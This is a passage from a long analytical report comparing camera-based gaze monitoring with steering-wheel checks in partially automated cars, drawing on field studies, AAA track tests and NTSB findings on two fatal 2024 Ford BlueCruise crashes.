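Objects and the driver's posture can also block the camera's view. Miller and colleagues reviewed clips in which the camera systems' results differed greatly from the human reviewers' judgments. They attributed 33% to the steering wheel covering the camera during a turn, 28% to the driver's arms or hands, and 5% to seating position. In more than half of the remaining clips, the driver wore glasses or sunglasses. The researchers call these explanations inconclusive, but all of these conditions occur in ordinary driving. In other clips the system reported the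 gaze as "unknown", sometimes because a drink container was in the way.

Sometimes the system loses track of the driver's head and returns no valid gaze. *Context-Aware Causal Gaze Forecasting for Human-Vehicle Interaction During In-Cabin Tracking Dropouts* (2026) addresses these gaps by forecasting where the driver is likely to be looking. A forecast may be a reasonable way to bridge a short gap, but it is a poor basis for enforcement because the driver may be doing something unusual at that moment.

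A carmaker has to decide how the car should respond when the camera can't determine where the driver is looking. If the car treats an "unknown" result as inattention, people in sunglasses will receive reminders while watching the road and may learn to ignore them. Treating it as attention lets a driver escape monitoring by covering the camera. Falling back on the steering wheel sensors avoids both problems, but the car then checks only for hands on the wheel until the camera can track the driver's gaze again.

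Drivers' faces and sitting positions also differ, so software may work better for some people than for others. All 35 drivers in the Kanpur data were men, as were 22 of the 28 in Look Both Ways, so neither dataset is a strong test of accuracy for women. Calibration can correct for some individual differences. In Cao and colleagues' simulator, participants looked at 25 dots while the software learned how their gaze related to the screen, which reduced the average error to 0.38°. They then took the main test in the same session, in almost the same posture. Car owners would probably resent repeating the calibration before every journey, and Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether it still works after the camera's position changes.

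### Looking without seeing

Better cameras could reduce all of these errors, but they would not have helped the drivers on the Volvo test track who hit an obstacle while looking straight at it. Deng, Yang and Bian (2026), in *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles*, describe a related problem called a "looked-but-failed-to-see" error, in which a driver looks at a hazard without consciously perceiving it, often because they did not expect it or had too much else to think about.

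Researchers have tried to detect a wandering mind from eye movements. One common measure is percent road centre, the share of gaze that falls within a small area around the driver's most frequent line of sight. Kircher and colleagues describe a rule by Trent Victor that set a lower and an upper limit on this share. A share below 58% over a minute meant the driver was probably looking at something else, and a share above 92% meant the driver was probably staring ahead while thinking about something else. Attentive drivers on real roads averaged about 70% to 80%.

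*Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (Halin, Deliège and colleagues, 2025) tested such measures on 29 people in a driving simulator. Each person drove the same route six times, with and without a mental task at each of three levels of traffic and roadworks. For the task, a voice read out additions such as 83 + 42 and the driver answered aloud. An infrared camera behind the wheel recorded their gaze 60 times a second, and the researchers analysed about five minutes of highway driving from each trip. The drivers could use adaptive cruise control but always steered for themselves.

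Distracting drivers with sums slightly lowered percent road centre, the share of their gaze directed at the road ahead, from 76.1% to 73.3%. The researchers had expected a rise, based on earlier studies. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the variation between drives, which had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Switching on cruise control had a larger effect, raising the share from 71.9% to 75.8%. A car could not reliably detect distraction from this percentage alone.

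The researchers then separated the few seconds in which drivers were working out each answer from the periods in between. Gaze became more concentrated during the sums. In light traffic, for example, its horizontal spread was 6.6°, compared with 8.1° between sums. Between sums, gaze spread more widely than in the undistracted drives, perhaps because drivers were catching up on what they had missed, though the experiment did not test this. Averaging over the whole trip combined the two opposite effects.

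A system that looked for a narrow gaze might therefore flag a driver who is thinking hard and miss the same driver a few seconds later. Victor's 92% threshold would not have flagged the typical driver even during the sums, when percent road centre averaged 73% to 76%, although the two methods used different time windows. It is also unclear which threshold would suit a Level 2 car. Halin and colleagues found that gaze became more concentrated with cruise control, but they cite an earlier study in which it became more dispersed under Level 2 automation.

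More cameras can provide evidence about the driver's readiness to act. Rezaei and Azarmi's system uses front, side and over-the-shoulder views to track the driver's head, hands and posture, so it can detect when the hands are busy with something else. They designed it for takeovers in Level 3 cars. A Level 2 driver who faces forward with free hands but wrongly expects the car to brake might still look ready. The 2024 study of collision warnings included cases like this, in which observers agreed that an attentive driver needed a warning because they were failing to act.

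### What happens to the pictures

A cabin camera films the driver, often during a private conversation or with passengers nearby, but the car doesn't need to keep the footage to monitor gaze. Halin and colleagues' software processed each picture as it arrived and logged the angles of the face and gaze and how far the eyes were open. A car could do the same, apply its timing rule to those numbers, and delete each picture almost immediately.

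Developers have reasons to keep pictures, though. People could watch the cabin video afterwards, which is how Miller and colleagues discovered that steering wheels and arms were blocking the camera. Sharma and Chakraborty trained their software on 373,488 pairs of face and road pictures, a dataset they share with other researchers. Their drivers had signed consent forms for a study. Carmakers who want similar pictures from customers' cars would have to decide how to ask for them, how long to keep them and who may see them.

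Rezaei and Azarmi mention federated learning as a response to privacy concerns in the cabin. Each car trains a copy of the model on its own pictures and sends only the changes to the developer, who combines them with those from other cars. The pictures stay in the car, but the developer then has no video to check for the cause of an error.

Deleting the pictures leaves some privacy concerns, because the remaining numbers can show when a driver looked away or closed their eyes. Deng and colleagues list crash investigation and insurance among the possible uses of data about what drivers look at. A driver might accept a camera that prompts them to look up but object to an insurer receiving a record of every glance.

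## Do steering-wheel checks keep drivers attentive?

Steering-wheel checks get drivers to touch the wheel, but many drivers learn to do so while paying attention to something else. The fullest evidence comes from two studies that IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published in 2024. Volunteers drove either a Tesla or a Volvo for a month while cameras recorded them. Both cars checked for torque on the steering wheel.

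### A month with Autopilot

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. Twelve were men, and the average age was 39. After 90 minutes of training, each used a 2020 Tesla Model 3 as a personal car. The car had a cabin camera, but Autopilot did not yet use it to monitor the driver.

The car first gave a silent reminder on its central screen, showing a small grey icon of hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and a message to apply a slight turning force to the wheel. If the driver did nothing, the icon turned red and the car sounded one tone, then two. Finally, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and disabled Autosteer for the rest of the drive. Drivers could stop the sequence by nudging the wheel, turning a dial on it or pressing a stalk.

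The volunteers drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 reminders. They ended 98% of these at the silent stage, after about three seconds on average. Analysts labelled the driver's hands, eyes and activities in video of each reminder and the ten seconds before and after it. The rates and durations below are statistical estimates that allow for differences between drivers, but the lockout figures are counts.

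| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 284 | 328 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder (s) | 3.45 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.08 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

First-stage reminders became 26% more frequent over the month, while escalations fell by 64%. Around these reminders, the share of time that drivers had both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. The share of time spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by nine percentage points, as did the share spent looking down or over the shoulder.

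Drivers also looked at the central screen eight points less, so the total time their eyes were off the road probably changed little. But because the screen shows the speed and the state of Autopilot, a driver who looks at their lap instead is probably less involved in the driving.

About half of the first-stage reminders (52%) appeared when the driver already had a hand on the wheel, because a resting hand may not produce enough torque to register. That share fell from 80% in the first week to 43% in the fourth. Combined with the rates in the table, these shares imply that reminders to drivers with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 140 per 1,000 miles, while reminders to drivers with no hands on it rose from about 50 to 190. The video was too poor to show the drivers' hands in almost a fifth of cases, so these figures are rough. They suggest that drivers learned to satisfy the sensor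 when holding the wheel, but also let go of it far more often.

The reminders drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before a first-stage reminder and 56% during it, while their time looking at the screen rose from 12% to 32%. They looked back at the road soon afterwards. For a driver who was already holding the wheel and watching traffic, such a reminder was a brief distraction with no benefit.

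### Quicker responses and more distraction

A driver can respond to reminders faster and still spend more time distracted, because a nudge of the wheel resets the car's timer whatever the driver does next. Suppose a car waits 30 seconds before its first reminder, and a driver who is reading messages nudges the wheel three seconds after each reminder. In ten minutes the driver will answer about 18 reminders, and the warnings will never escalate. A beginner who missed the silent reminders would set off the alarms, though both drivers might spend the same ten minutes reading.

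Each first-stage reminder was about 0.4 seconds shorter in the fourth week than in the first, but reminders became so much more frequent that their total time on screen rose from about 15 to 17 minutes per 1,000 miles. When drivers took both hands off the wheel after a reminder ended, they did so about a second sooner in the fourth week than in the first. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, warned that if drivers learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds," they will do that.

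The shorter reminders don't necessarily show that drivers reacted faster. Drivers whose hands were off the wheel took 2.77 seconds to put a hand back in the first week and 2.81 seconds in the fourth. The reminders may have become shorter because drivers who were already holding the wheel had learned how hard to nudge it.

Frequent short lapses could be safer than a few long ones. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) notes that the odds of a crash rise the longer a driver's attention wanders, but that at some point short lapses become so frequent that the attention between them has little value. The Tesla study can't show where that point lies because the analysts examined only the seconds around each reminder, not whole trips.

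### What drivers did after a lockout

Sixteen reminders escalated until the driver was locked out of Autopilot. Four of the 14 drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts, and one of them for 12. After five of the lockouts, the driver tried to switch Autopilot back on, in two cases within two seconds and in the other three after two to five minutes. Mueller and colleagues suggest that some drivers had not seen or understood the lockout message.

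Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, and the researchers conclude that the slowdown and lockout deter serious misuse. That is plausible, but other escalations fell too, and most drivers never experienced a lockout. Drivers may have wanted to avoid another lockout, been annoyed by the noise, or learned better when to nudge the wheel. Because most of the lockouts came from one person, the data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

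In eight of the nine lockouts where the video showed the driver's hands, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel when the first reminder appeared. Those drivers then let the warnings run to the end, so a hand on the wheel did not mean they were following what the car was doing. Across all the reminders, escalation was more likely when drivers spent more time on activities unrelated to driving and less likely when they kept two hands on the wheel. That analysis included only 30 escalations, because analysts often could not see the driver's eyes or hands.

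Mueller and colleagues suggest that a car could remind drivers sooner if they keep triggering reminders. This would make it harder to use a phone and nudge the wheel only when reminded. They have not tested the idea, and with a torque sensor it would also penalise drivers who hold the wheel lightly.

### Hands on the wheel and eyes elsewhere

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) studied 29 people who drove a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. They recorded behaviour throughout highway trips, including driving without automation for comparison. They mainly measured the share of time drivers spent on visual-manual activities, which are tasks that occupy the eyes and hands, such as handling a phone, eating, grooming or using the car's controls.

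Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Group A (10 people) drove before either update. Group B (10 people) drove after the first, which kept lane centering active through more curves and past more exits. Group C (9 people) drove after the second, which added a red warning icon and more urgent sounds to the hands-on-wheel reminder.

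| Group | Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were cautious at first and were distracted less often with Pilot Assist than without it, but this had reversed by the second half of the month. Group C was distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist from the start. According to IIHS's summary, all three groups were distracted more often with the system than without it, but for A and B this was true only in the last two weeks. Weighted by hours driven, A and B were each distracted about 11% of the time with Pilot Assist over the whole month, slightly less than in manual driving.

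The late increase in groups A and B is also based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, group A used Pilot Assist for a total of about an hour and group B for about 36 minutes, so one driver eating a long meal could change the result considerably. Group C used it for almost 26 hours over the month, which makes its percentages more reliable. But the measure of distraction includes holding a phone, so a driver could count as distracted while looking at the road.

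Group C's results do not show that better lane centering or louder reminders made drivers less attentive, because the researchers also made other changes. They required group C drivers to commute at least 100 miles a week on highways, and they stressed the automation's benefits in training, whereas groups A and B had heard more about its limits. Any of these changes could have made group C more relaxed.

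Drivers can keep their hands on the wheel and still be distracted, which a system that checks only the wheel would miss. Group C drivers had both hands off the wheel for no more than 2% of their time with Pilot Assist, yet they were distracted for more than 30% of it. Group B drivers almost never let go, but they were still distracted for a quarter of the time in the last two weeks. The Volvo drivers largely obeyed the hands-on rule, although the analysts also counted steering with a knee as hands on the wheel.

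### The earlier Volvo trial

Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) had already studied Group A's ten drivers in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*. They found that the drivers became more likely to handle a phone or let go of the wheel as they got used to Pilot Assist. With adaptive cruise control alone, the drivers were no more disengaged than in manual driving. Because the drivers are the same, the earlier trial does not independently confirm the 2024 result.

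IIHS later corrected errors in how its researchers had coded this trial's video. The corrected data showed that after a month, the drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start (originally reported as twice), and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as in manual driving (originally reported as 12).

The 2024 paper gives a similar estimate for hands-free driving. With Pilot Assist in the last two weeks, group A's odds of having both hands off the wheel were 17.4 times those in manual driving and 9.6 times those with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks. The share of time involved was small, rising from 0.5% to 6.2%, or less than four minutes per hour. The plausible range for the 17.4 figure is 3.4 to 88, so the direction of the change is much better established than its size.

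### Where the eyes go

Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, analysed 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off in non-emergency highway driving. With Autopilot on, drivers' off-road glances were longer, and fewer of their glances away from the road ahead were related to driving. The longest and most frequent glances were down or towards the central screen and unrelated to driving. Of these, 22% lasted more than two seconds, the limit that many gaze rules use.

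Glances at the road were about as long with Autopilot on as off. However, all the glances came from around the moment when the driver took back control, when people may be more alert than in the middle of a long, uneventful stretch.

The same team's *Visual attention and steering wheel control* covers 16 people driving their own Teslas. The proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32% immediately after the drivers switched Autopilot on, and they looked down and at the central screen more. They seem to have treated switching the system on as permission to do something else, since the change happened too quickly for a gradual loss of vigilance to explain it.

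Drivers do not always look away more as they gain experience. In one experiment in the newer study *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, drivers looked off the road about 20% of the time, and the share did not change significantly over five drives. This may be because city streets give drivers more to watch than highways do, or because five drives are too few to produce the change that took Volvo's drivers two weeks.

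### How much can wheel checks be blamed?

Drivers in these studies were often distracted despite a wheel check. None of the studies compared a car that checks the wheel with an otherwise identical car that does not, so they cannot show how distracted the same drivers would have been without one. Escalations fell by almost two-thirds in the Tesla study, so the reminders clearly influenced behaviour. A wheel check also catches a driver who has stopped responding, such as one who has fallen asleep with no hand on the wheel.

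Drivers chose when to switch the automation on, which also weakens the comparison between automated and manual driving. They may have done so on quiet stretches of road, where they would have been tempted to pick up a phone anyway. Reagan and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only highway driving above 25 mph, but traffic can be light or heavy at those speeds.

The cars are also out of date. The Volvo drivers took part between 2016 and 2019, and the Teslas ran a dozen software versions from 2021 and 2022, before the December 2023 recall changed Autopilot's reminders. The Tesla volunteers were new to both the car and its automation, so unfamiliarity with the dashboard may explain some of their early behaviour.

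Both 2024 studies measured distraction, not crashes. Reagan and colleagues point out that, all else being equal, eating or using a phone should be less dangerous when the car is keeping its lane and following distance. The benefit disappears if drivers do these things much more often, or if they are looking down when the automation fails. The Volvo study does not show which effect is larger.

### The case for hands on the wheel

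Drivers who already had their hands on the wheel responded faster and made smaller corrections in several studies cited in *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024). In one of them, 14 people drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise, a hands-free system, for a month. When the system asked them to take over, they took 1.8 seconds with a hand on the wheel and 2.4 seconds without.

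At 70 mph, a car travels 19 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds. If it is pointing one degree off the direction of its lane, it also drifts about 33 cm sideways, over a third of the space between a typical car and the lane line. But the drivers chose when to hold the wheel, and some may have done so because they already expected trouble.

This is compatible with the Volvo test-track finding that a hands-on rule did not make drivers respond sooner. Drivers on the test track got no warning that they had to steer. Drivers in the Cadillac got an alert, and having a hand on the wheel saved them the time of reaching for it.

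Lee and colleagues explain that in manual driving a driver's gaze guides the hands, and that this link breaks down when the car steers. They describe an earlier experiment in which drivers with automatic steering looked further ahead and drove less steadily after taking back control to avoid an obstacle. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* cites evidence that in hands-off Level 2 driving people's gaze is more scattered and they look less at the centre of the road.

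This is a good reason to keep drivers steering, but a weaker reason to check that they are touching the wheel. Neither resting a hand on the wheel nor nudging it every half minute restores the link while the car is steering.

### Letting the driver steer too

Some carmakers use cooperative steering, in which lane centering stays on while the driver moves the car within its lane, for example to leave more room for a truck. When Mueller and colleagues ran their survey in 2023 and 2024, Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist worked this way, while Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise stopped steering when the driver steered. Defenders of the second design argue that it avoids mode confusion by making clear who is steering.

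The survey asked 1,260 regular users of the four systems what they would do in three filmed situations: an empty highway, a pickup with a trailer driving on the lane line beside them, and the same pickup weaving in and out of its lane. On the empty highway, owners of both kinds of system were about equally likely to say they would keep both hands off the wheel. Owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely than the other owners to say so when the pickup was on the lane line, and 48% less likely when it was weaving. They were also 26% to 36% more likely, depending on the situation, to say they would steer to one side of the lane.

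Few people in any group said they would keep their hands off the wheel. If they were beside a weaving pickup, about 10% of Tesla and General Motors owners said they would, compared with 5% of Ford and Nissan owners. Much of that gap is due to Nissan owners, at 3%. The figure was 7% for Ford owners, 9% for Tesla owners and 11% for General Motors owners.

The survey respondents watched a video and said what they would do, but they may act differently on the road. The owners had also chosen their cars, and people who like to steer may prefer a car that lets them. The researchers allowed for how often each person usually drove hands-free, but could not rule out other differences between the groups.

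Most owners in every group, including those whose system switched off when they steered, also believed that their system stayed on, so any influence the design has on them must come mainly through habit. Alexandra Mueller suggests in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) that having to reactivate the system each time may make people less willing to step in.

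The Tesla and Nissan systems required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but 45% of Tesla owners and 38% of Nissan owners thought they could drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer. Only 19% of Tesla owners said they never took both hands off the wheel.

Cooperative steering could give drivers something useful to do with their hands between reminders, and it removes the risk that a firm nudge of the wheel will switch off the lane centering. But most Level 2 systems are designed for fairly straight highways, where drivers have little steering to do. Mueller and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to keep drivers steering on such roads for long periods.

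## Do cameras keep drivers more attentive than wheel checks?

When a driver looks away, cameras give an alert much sooner than most wheel checks do. The evidence that cameras make drivers look away less, or that they prevent crashes, is much weaker. In early 2024, two Fords with working gaze monitoring hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. In the last five seconds before each crash, the software classed the driver as attentive.

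### Four cars on a toll road

In *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), the American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, compared cameras with steering-wheel checks on a toll road in southern California. Four researchers took turns in four cars. A Cadillac Escalade with Super Cruise and a Subaru Forester had infrared cameras facing the driver. A Hyundai Santa Fe and a Tesla Model 3 monitored drivers through the steering wheel. The Tesla also had a cabin camera but did not use it for monitoring at the time.

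A researcher drove at 63 mph behind a lead vehicle while a colleague in the passenger seat watched the traffic. The driver took both hands off the wheel and stared at a marker for ten minutes. In one run the marker was at the bottom of the steering wheel, so the driver looked down without lowering their head. In another it was on the centre console, so the driver's head turned too. After each alert, the driver held the wheel and watched the road for about five seconds before looking away again. In a third run, the driver tried to prevent alerts by occasionally moving the wheel, their head or their eyes. The researchers did all three runs by day and by night.

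| Test | Average time to alert, camera cars | Average time to alert, wheel cars | Time disengaged, camera cars | Time disengaged, wheel cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes down, head up | 8 s | 58 s | 59% | 92% |
| Head and eyes towards the console | 5 s | 56 s | 51% | 92% |
| Trying to avoid alerts | 135 s | 339 s | 93% | Almost 100% |

AAA published some of these results only as differences between the two groups, so several figures in the table are approximate. At 63 mph, the cars with wheel checks travelled about 1.6 km before alerting a driver who was looking down, while the cars with cameras travelled between 140 and 225 metres.

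The percentages tell us less than the times do. AAA counted exactly five seconds of attention for every alert, so the result for any one run depends only on how quickly the alerts came:

share of time disengaged = time to alert ÷ (time to alert + 5 seconds)

For a car with wheel checks that took 58 seconds to alert the driver, this gives 58 ÷ 63, or 92%. A real driver might watch the road for a minute after an alert, or look down again immediately. AAA warns against treating the figures as a measure of how much drivers disengage in practice.

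Much of the gap in alert times also comes from how long carmakers set the timer. The Tesla gave its alert after 37 to 39 seconds every time, while the Hyundai's delay varied from less than 20 seconds to about two minutes. Ford's hands-on system warns after 15 seconds without torque on the wheel. A car that checks the wheel with that setting would have closed most of the gap, but it would also have given more needless reminders to drivers with a light grip.

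The test also favored the wheel checks because the researchers always let go of the wheel. If they had kept a hand on it while looking down, a torque check might never have alerted them, however short its timer.

Darkness made no notable difference to the camera cars, thanks to their infrared lighting. Low sun on the driver's face modestly delayed the alerts when the driver had moved only their eyes.

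The result is old and covers only two cars of each kind, from the 2020 and 2021 model years. Tesla has since begun monitoring drivers with its cabin camera. Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, began rating Level 2 systems in 2023 and IIHS followed in 2024, but the NTSB notes that their ratings of some vehicles differ. These ratings assess a car's design and do not measure how attentive its owners are. The NTSB considers monitoring both torque and gaze an improvement on monitoring torque alone, because a camera directly shows where the driver is looking. It does not base this view on a new side-by-side test.

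### Learning to satisfy a camera

AAA's researchers tried to avoid alerts without using weights or other devices. They succeeded for an average of 2 minutes 15 seconds in cars that monitored the driver with a camera and 5 minutes 39 seconds in cars that monitored the steering wheel. In the steering-wheel cars this took minimal effort, and some runs passed without an alert. Avoiding alerts was harder in the camera cars, and the researchers had to keep glancing at the road, so they at least saw the traffic now and then.

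The test drivers also seem to have quickly gotten better at avoiding alerts. In three of the four cars, they went longer without one at night than during the day. AAA attributes this to practice rather than darkness, which had made no difference in the other runs. Owners, who have months to practice, could learn the same tricks.

The camera cars also did not penalise repeated lapses. At one alert every 8 seconds, with a 5-second pause after each, a driver would receive about 46 alerts in ten minutes. The researchers received dozens, but the automation stayed available because they responded to each one promptly. AAA recommended that cars disable the automation for the rest of the drive after too many first-stage alerts, even if the driver responds to each one. This would close the loophole that drivers used in the month-long Tesla study.

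### Do drivers look away less?

AAA's test can't show whether cameras keep drivers more attentive than wheel checks, because its researchers were told to look away. Cameras probably have some effect, since reading a message is harder if the car interrupts every few seconds, and AAA suggests that the extra effort of fooling a camera may put some drivers off. But drivers might also look up just often enough to avoid alerts.

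The evidence from drivers of hands-free cars is thin. The Volvo and Tesla field studies reveal little about cameras, because those cars checked the steering wheel. The month-long Cadillac study did involve gaze monitoring, but its takeover times show how fast drivers responded to a request to steer, not how often they looked away or how they would handle a hazard without such a request.

Owners' answers in the IIHS survey described earlier were the opposite of what one would expect if cameras made drivers more cautious. Users of Super Cruise, which monitors gaze, were the most comfortable treating their cars as self-driving and the most likely to say that an activity they considered unsafe in ordinary driving became safe with the system on. Users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, which was meant to be used with hands on the wheel, were the least likely to say so.

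The survey's results could have other explanations, though. Television commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song, which may have shaped what buyers expected. Differences in age and sex between the groups could also have affected the results. And people's opinions about what is safe are a poor measure of where they look while driving. The survey is a reason to doubt that gaze monitoring corrects overconfidence, but it does not show that Super Cruise drivers looked away more than they would have without a camera.

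### San Antonio: short looks at the road

The two crashes of 2024 provide the most detailed public record of gaze monitoring in use. Both cars were 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. The software classed a driver as distracted after five continuous seconds of looking away from the windscreen. It then showed a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver did not look back at the road, it added a continuous sound and a vibration or other tactile alert, and finally braked the car to about 6 mph or a stop. A glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds reset the count.

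On the night of 24 February, a man was driving a Ford on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, following navigation directions to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in his lane. A Chevrolet ahead of him changed lanes to avoid it, but the Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph without braking or swerving. The Honda's driver, who had been drinking heavily, died.

BlueCruise alerted the Ford driver to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, then recorded his gaze for the last five seconds. The table below compares Ford's timer with AttenD, the buffer rule described earlier, assuming AttenD's two-second buffer was full at the start.

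| Driver's gaze | Duration (s) | Ford timer at the end (s) | AttenD buffer at the end (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Road | 0.4 | 0 (reset) | 0.9 |
| Central screen | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Road | 0.4 | 0 (reset) | 0.3 |
| Central screen | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Road | 0.2 | 0 (reset) | 0.1 |

The driver looked at the screen for four of the five seconds, but Ford's timer never reached two seconds. The software gave no alert and classed him as attentive with medium to high confidence. He later told Ford he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

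AttenD would have classed the Ford's driver as distracted 2.3 seconds before the crash, when the Ford was 77 metres from the Honda. A hard stop from the Ford's speed takes roughly 70 metres on a dry road, not counting reaction time. A warning then would probably have come too late for braking alone to prevent the crash, though he might have steered around the Honda.

A stricter rule might have helped more by alerting the driver earlier. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Under Euro NCAP's three-second limit on a single glance away from the road, both alerts he received would have come at least two seconds earlier. Its limit of ten seconds looking away in any 30 might also have triggered an alert, but that count resets when the driver looks at the road for two seconds, and he may have done so during gaps in Ford's data.

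His behaviour resembles that of the Tesla drivers who nudged the wheel to end a reminder. Nobody knows whether he was looking up to avoid an alert or simply following the map, and one driver can't show how common the pattern is. Either way, a token action was enough to satisfy the rule, as it is with a torque check.

### Philadelphia: a phone in front of the road

In the early hours of 3 March, another driver was travelling in a Ford at about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. Two cars had stopped in the left lane, one apparently to help the other. A driver ahead of the Ford swerved around them and lost control. The Ford then hit the rear car, and the drivers of both stopped cars died.

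This driver received one alert, 26 seconds before the crash. Three seconds after the alert, the system recorded her eyes as back on the road, and for the last five seconds before the crash it classed her as attentive with high confidence. A cabin camera image from two seconds before impact shows her facing forward with her eyes open. It also shows the lower edge of a dark, rectangular object in her left hand, at the top of the steering wheel.

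NTSB investigators recreated the scene in a stationary Mach-E in November 2024. They asked a man of similar height to the driver to sit as she had, hold a phone at the top of the wheel and look at it. The software recorded him as looking at the windscreen whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the wheel with no phone there, it correctly recorded him as looking at the instruments.

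A camera on the steering column records the driver's face but not what is between the face and the windscreen. A driver can therefore hide a phone from the software by raising it into their view of the road, although the phone then blocks part of that view. The test involved one man in a parked car and shows only that the driver could have used a phone without receiving an alert, but the NTSB concluded that she probably did.

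Alcohol had also impaired her, and cannabis may have made this worse. Ford designed its camera system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or intoxication. Even a gaze rule that detected the phone could have missed a driver who was looking at the road but too impaired to react.

### Why the cars did not brake

In both crashes, the driver was effectively the only safeguard. Ford had designed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at high speed, because it could mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car and brake for no reason. The threshold was 65 mph according to the NTSB and 62 mph according to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), and both cars were going faster than either. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was on, but it needed high certainty about the obstacle and never braked.

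The crashes resemble those in the Volvo test-track experiment, except that the drivers in the experiment were looking at the obstacle, while the two Ford drivers were probably looking at a screen and a phone. The NTSB found that both Ford drivers had adequate opportunity to respond.

### Recommendations and investigations

The NTSB asked Ford to improve driver monitoring in its new vehicles so that the software warns drivers when short glances away from the road add up, distinguishes a real look at the road from a look at an object in front of it, and spaces alerts to minimize the time drivers spend looking away. The board asked NHTSA to require the same of all new Level 2 cars. It also asked Ford to stop drivers from switching off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise, and to limit speeding better.

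Before the board's hearing, Ford defended BlueCruise as "a convenience feature designed in accordance with industry standards for partial autonomy", according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026). Ford also said it had made careful development and marketing choices to keep the product safe and clear. After the hearing on 31 March 2026, David Shepardson of Reuters wrote that Ford had pointed to the Philadelphia driver's intoxication and promised to take the recommendations "under serious consideration".

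Ford's appeal to industry standards is a weak defence of its driver monitoring, because the United States has no binding standard for such systems. Its point about alcohol is fair for the Philadelphia crash, but police in San Antonio found no sign that the Ford driver there was intoxicated. The cars in both crashes ran the first version of BlueCruise, but Shepardson reports that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the crashes would still have happened with the updated version.

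NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation in April 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in January 2025. The analysis covers an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024. It concerns the system's limits in detecting stationary vehicles, especially at night and at highway speeds, and whether drivers can respond when the system reaches those limits. NHTSA requested further data from Ford in June 2025 in *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025). At the time of the hearing, NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending and had not announced a recall from them.

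Levin reports in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD* that a second generation of Ford's BlueCruise, due in 2027, will take a car from a highway's on-ramp to its off-ramp. The driver will have even less to do but will still have to supervise.

### Do cameras prevent crashes?

The two crashes show that gaze monitoring does not prevent every crash caused by inattention. It may still prevent some, but a driver who looks up in time and brakes leaves no crash to investigate. NHTSA has collected 2,004 reports of non-crash incidents in Fords with BlueCruise or with hands-on lane centering alone. Owners often described braking hard because the cruise control had failed to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle. Many of those drivers must have been watching the road, but the reports do not show whether an alert had made them look.

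Crash counts do not settle the question either. NHTSA found six frontal collisions with slow or stopped vehicles or other stationary objects. Four involved the 129,222 Mach-Es with BlueCruise, and two involved other models among the remaining 2.4 million Fords and Lincolns in its review, most of which have only the hands-on system. The Mach-Es, which allow hands-free driving with a camera, had more collisions per vehicle, but the counts are not adjusted for how many miles people drove with each system, on which roads or at what speeds.

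The counts are also incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called. Its cars did not automatically send the company a signal when an airbag deployed, so it may have missed other crashes.

*Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* (Dnistran) reports that BlueCruise drivers passed one billion hands-free miles in autumn 2026. Dividing a few known crashes by that total would not measure the camera's effect, even though the result would be reassuringly small. Measuring it would require a crash rate for similar cars on similar roads, with the same automation but a different form of monitoring.

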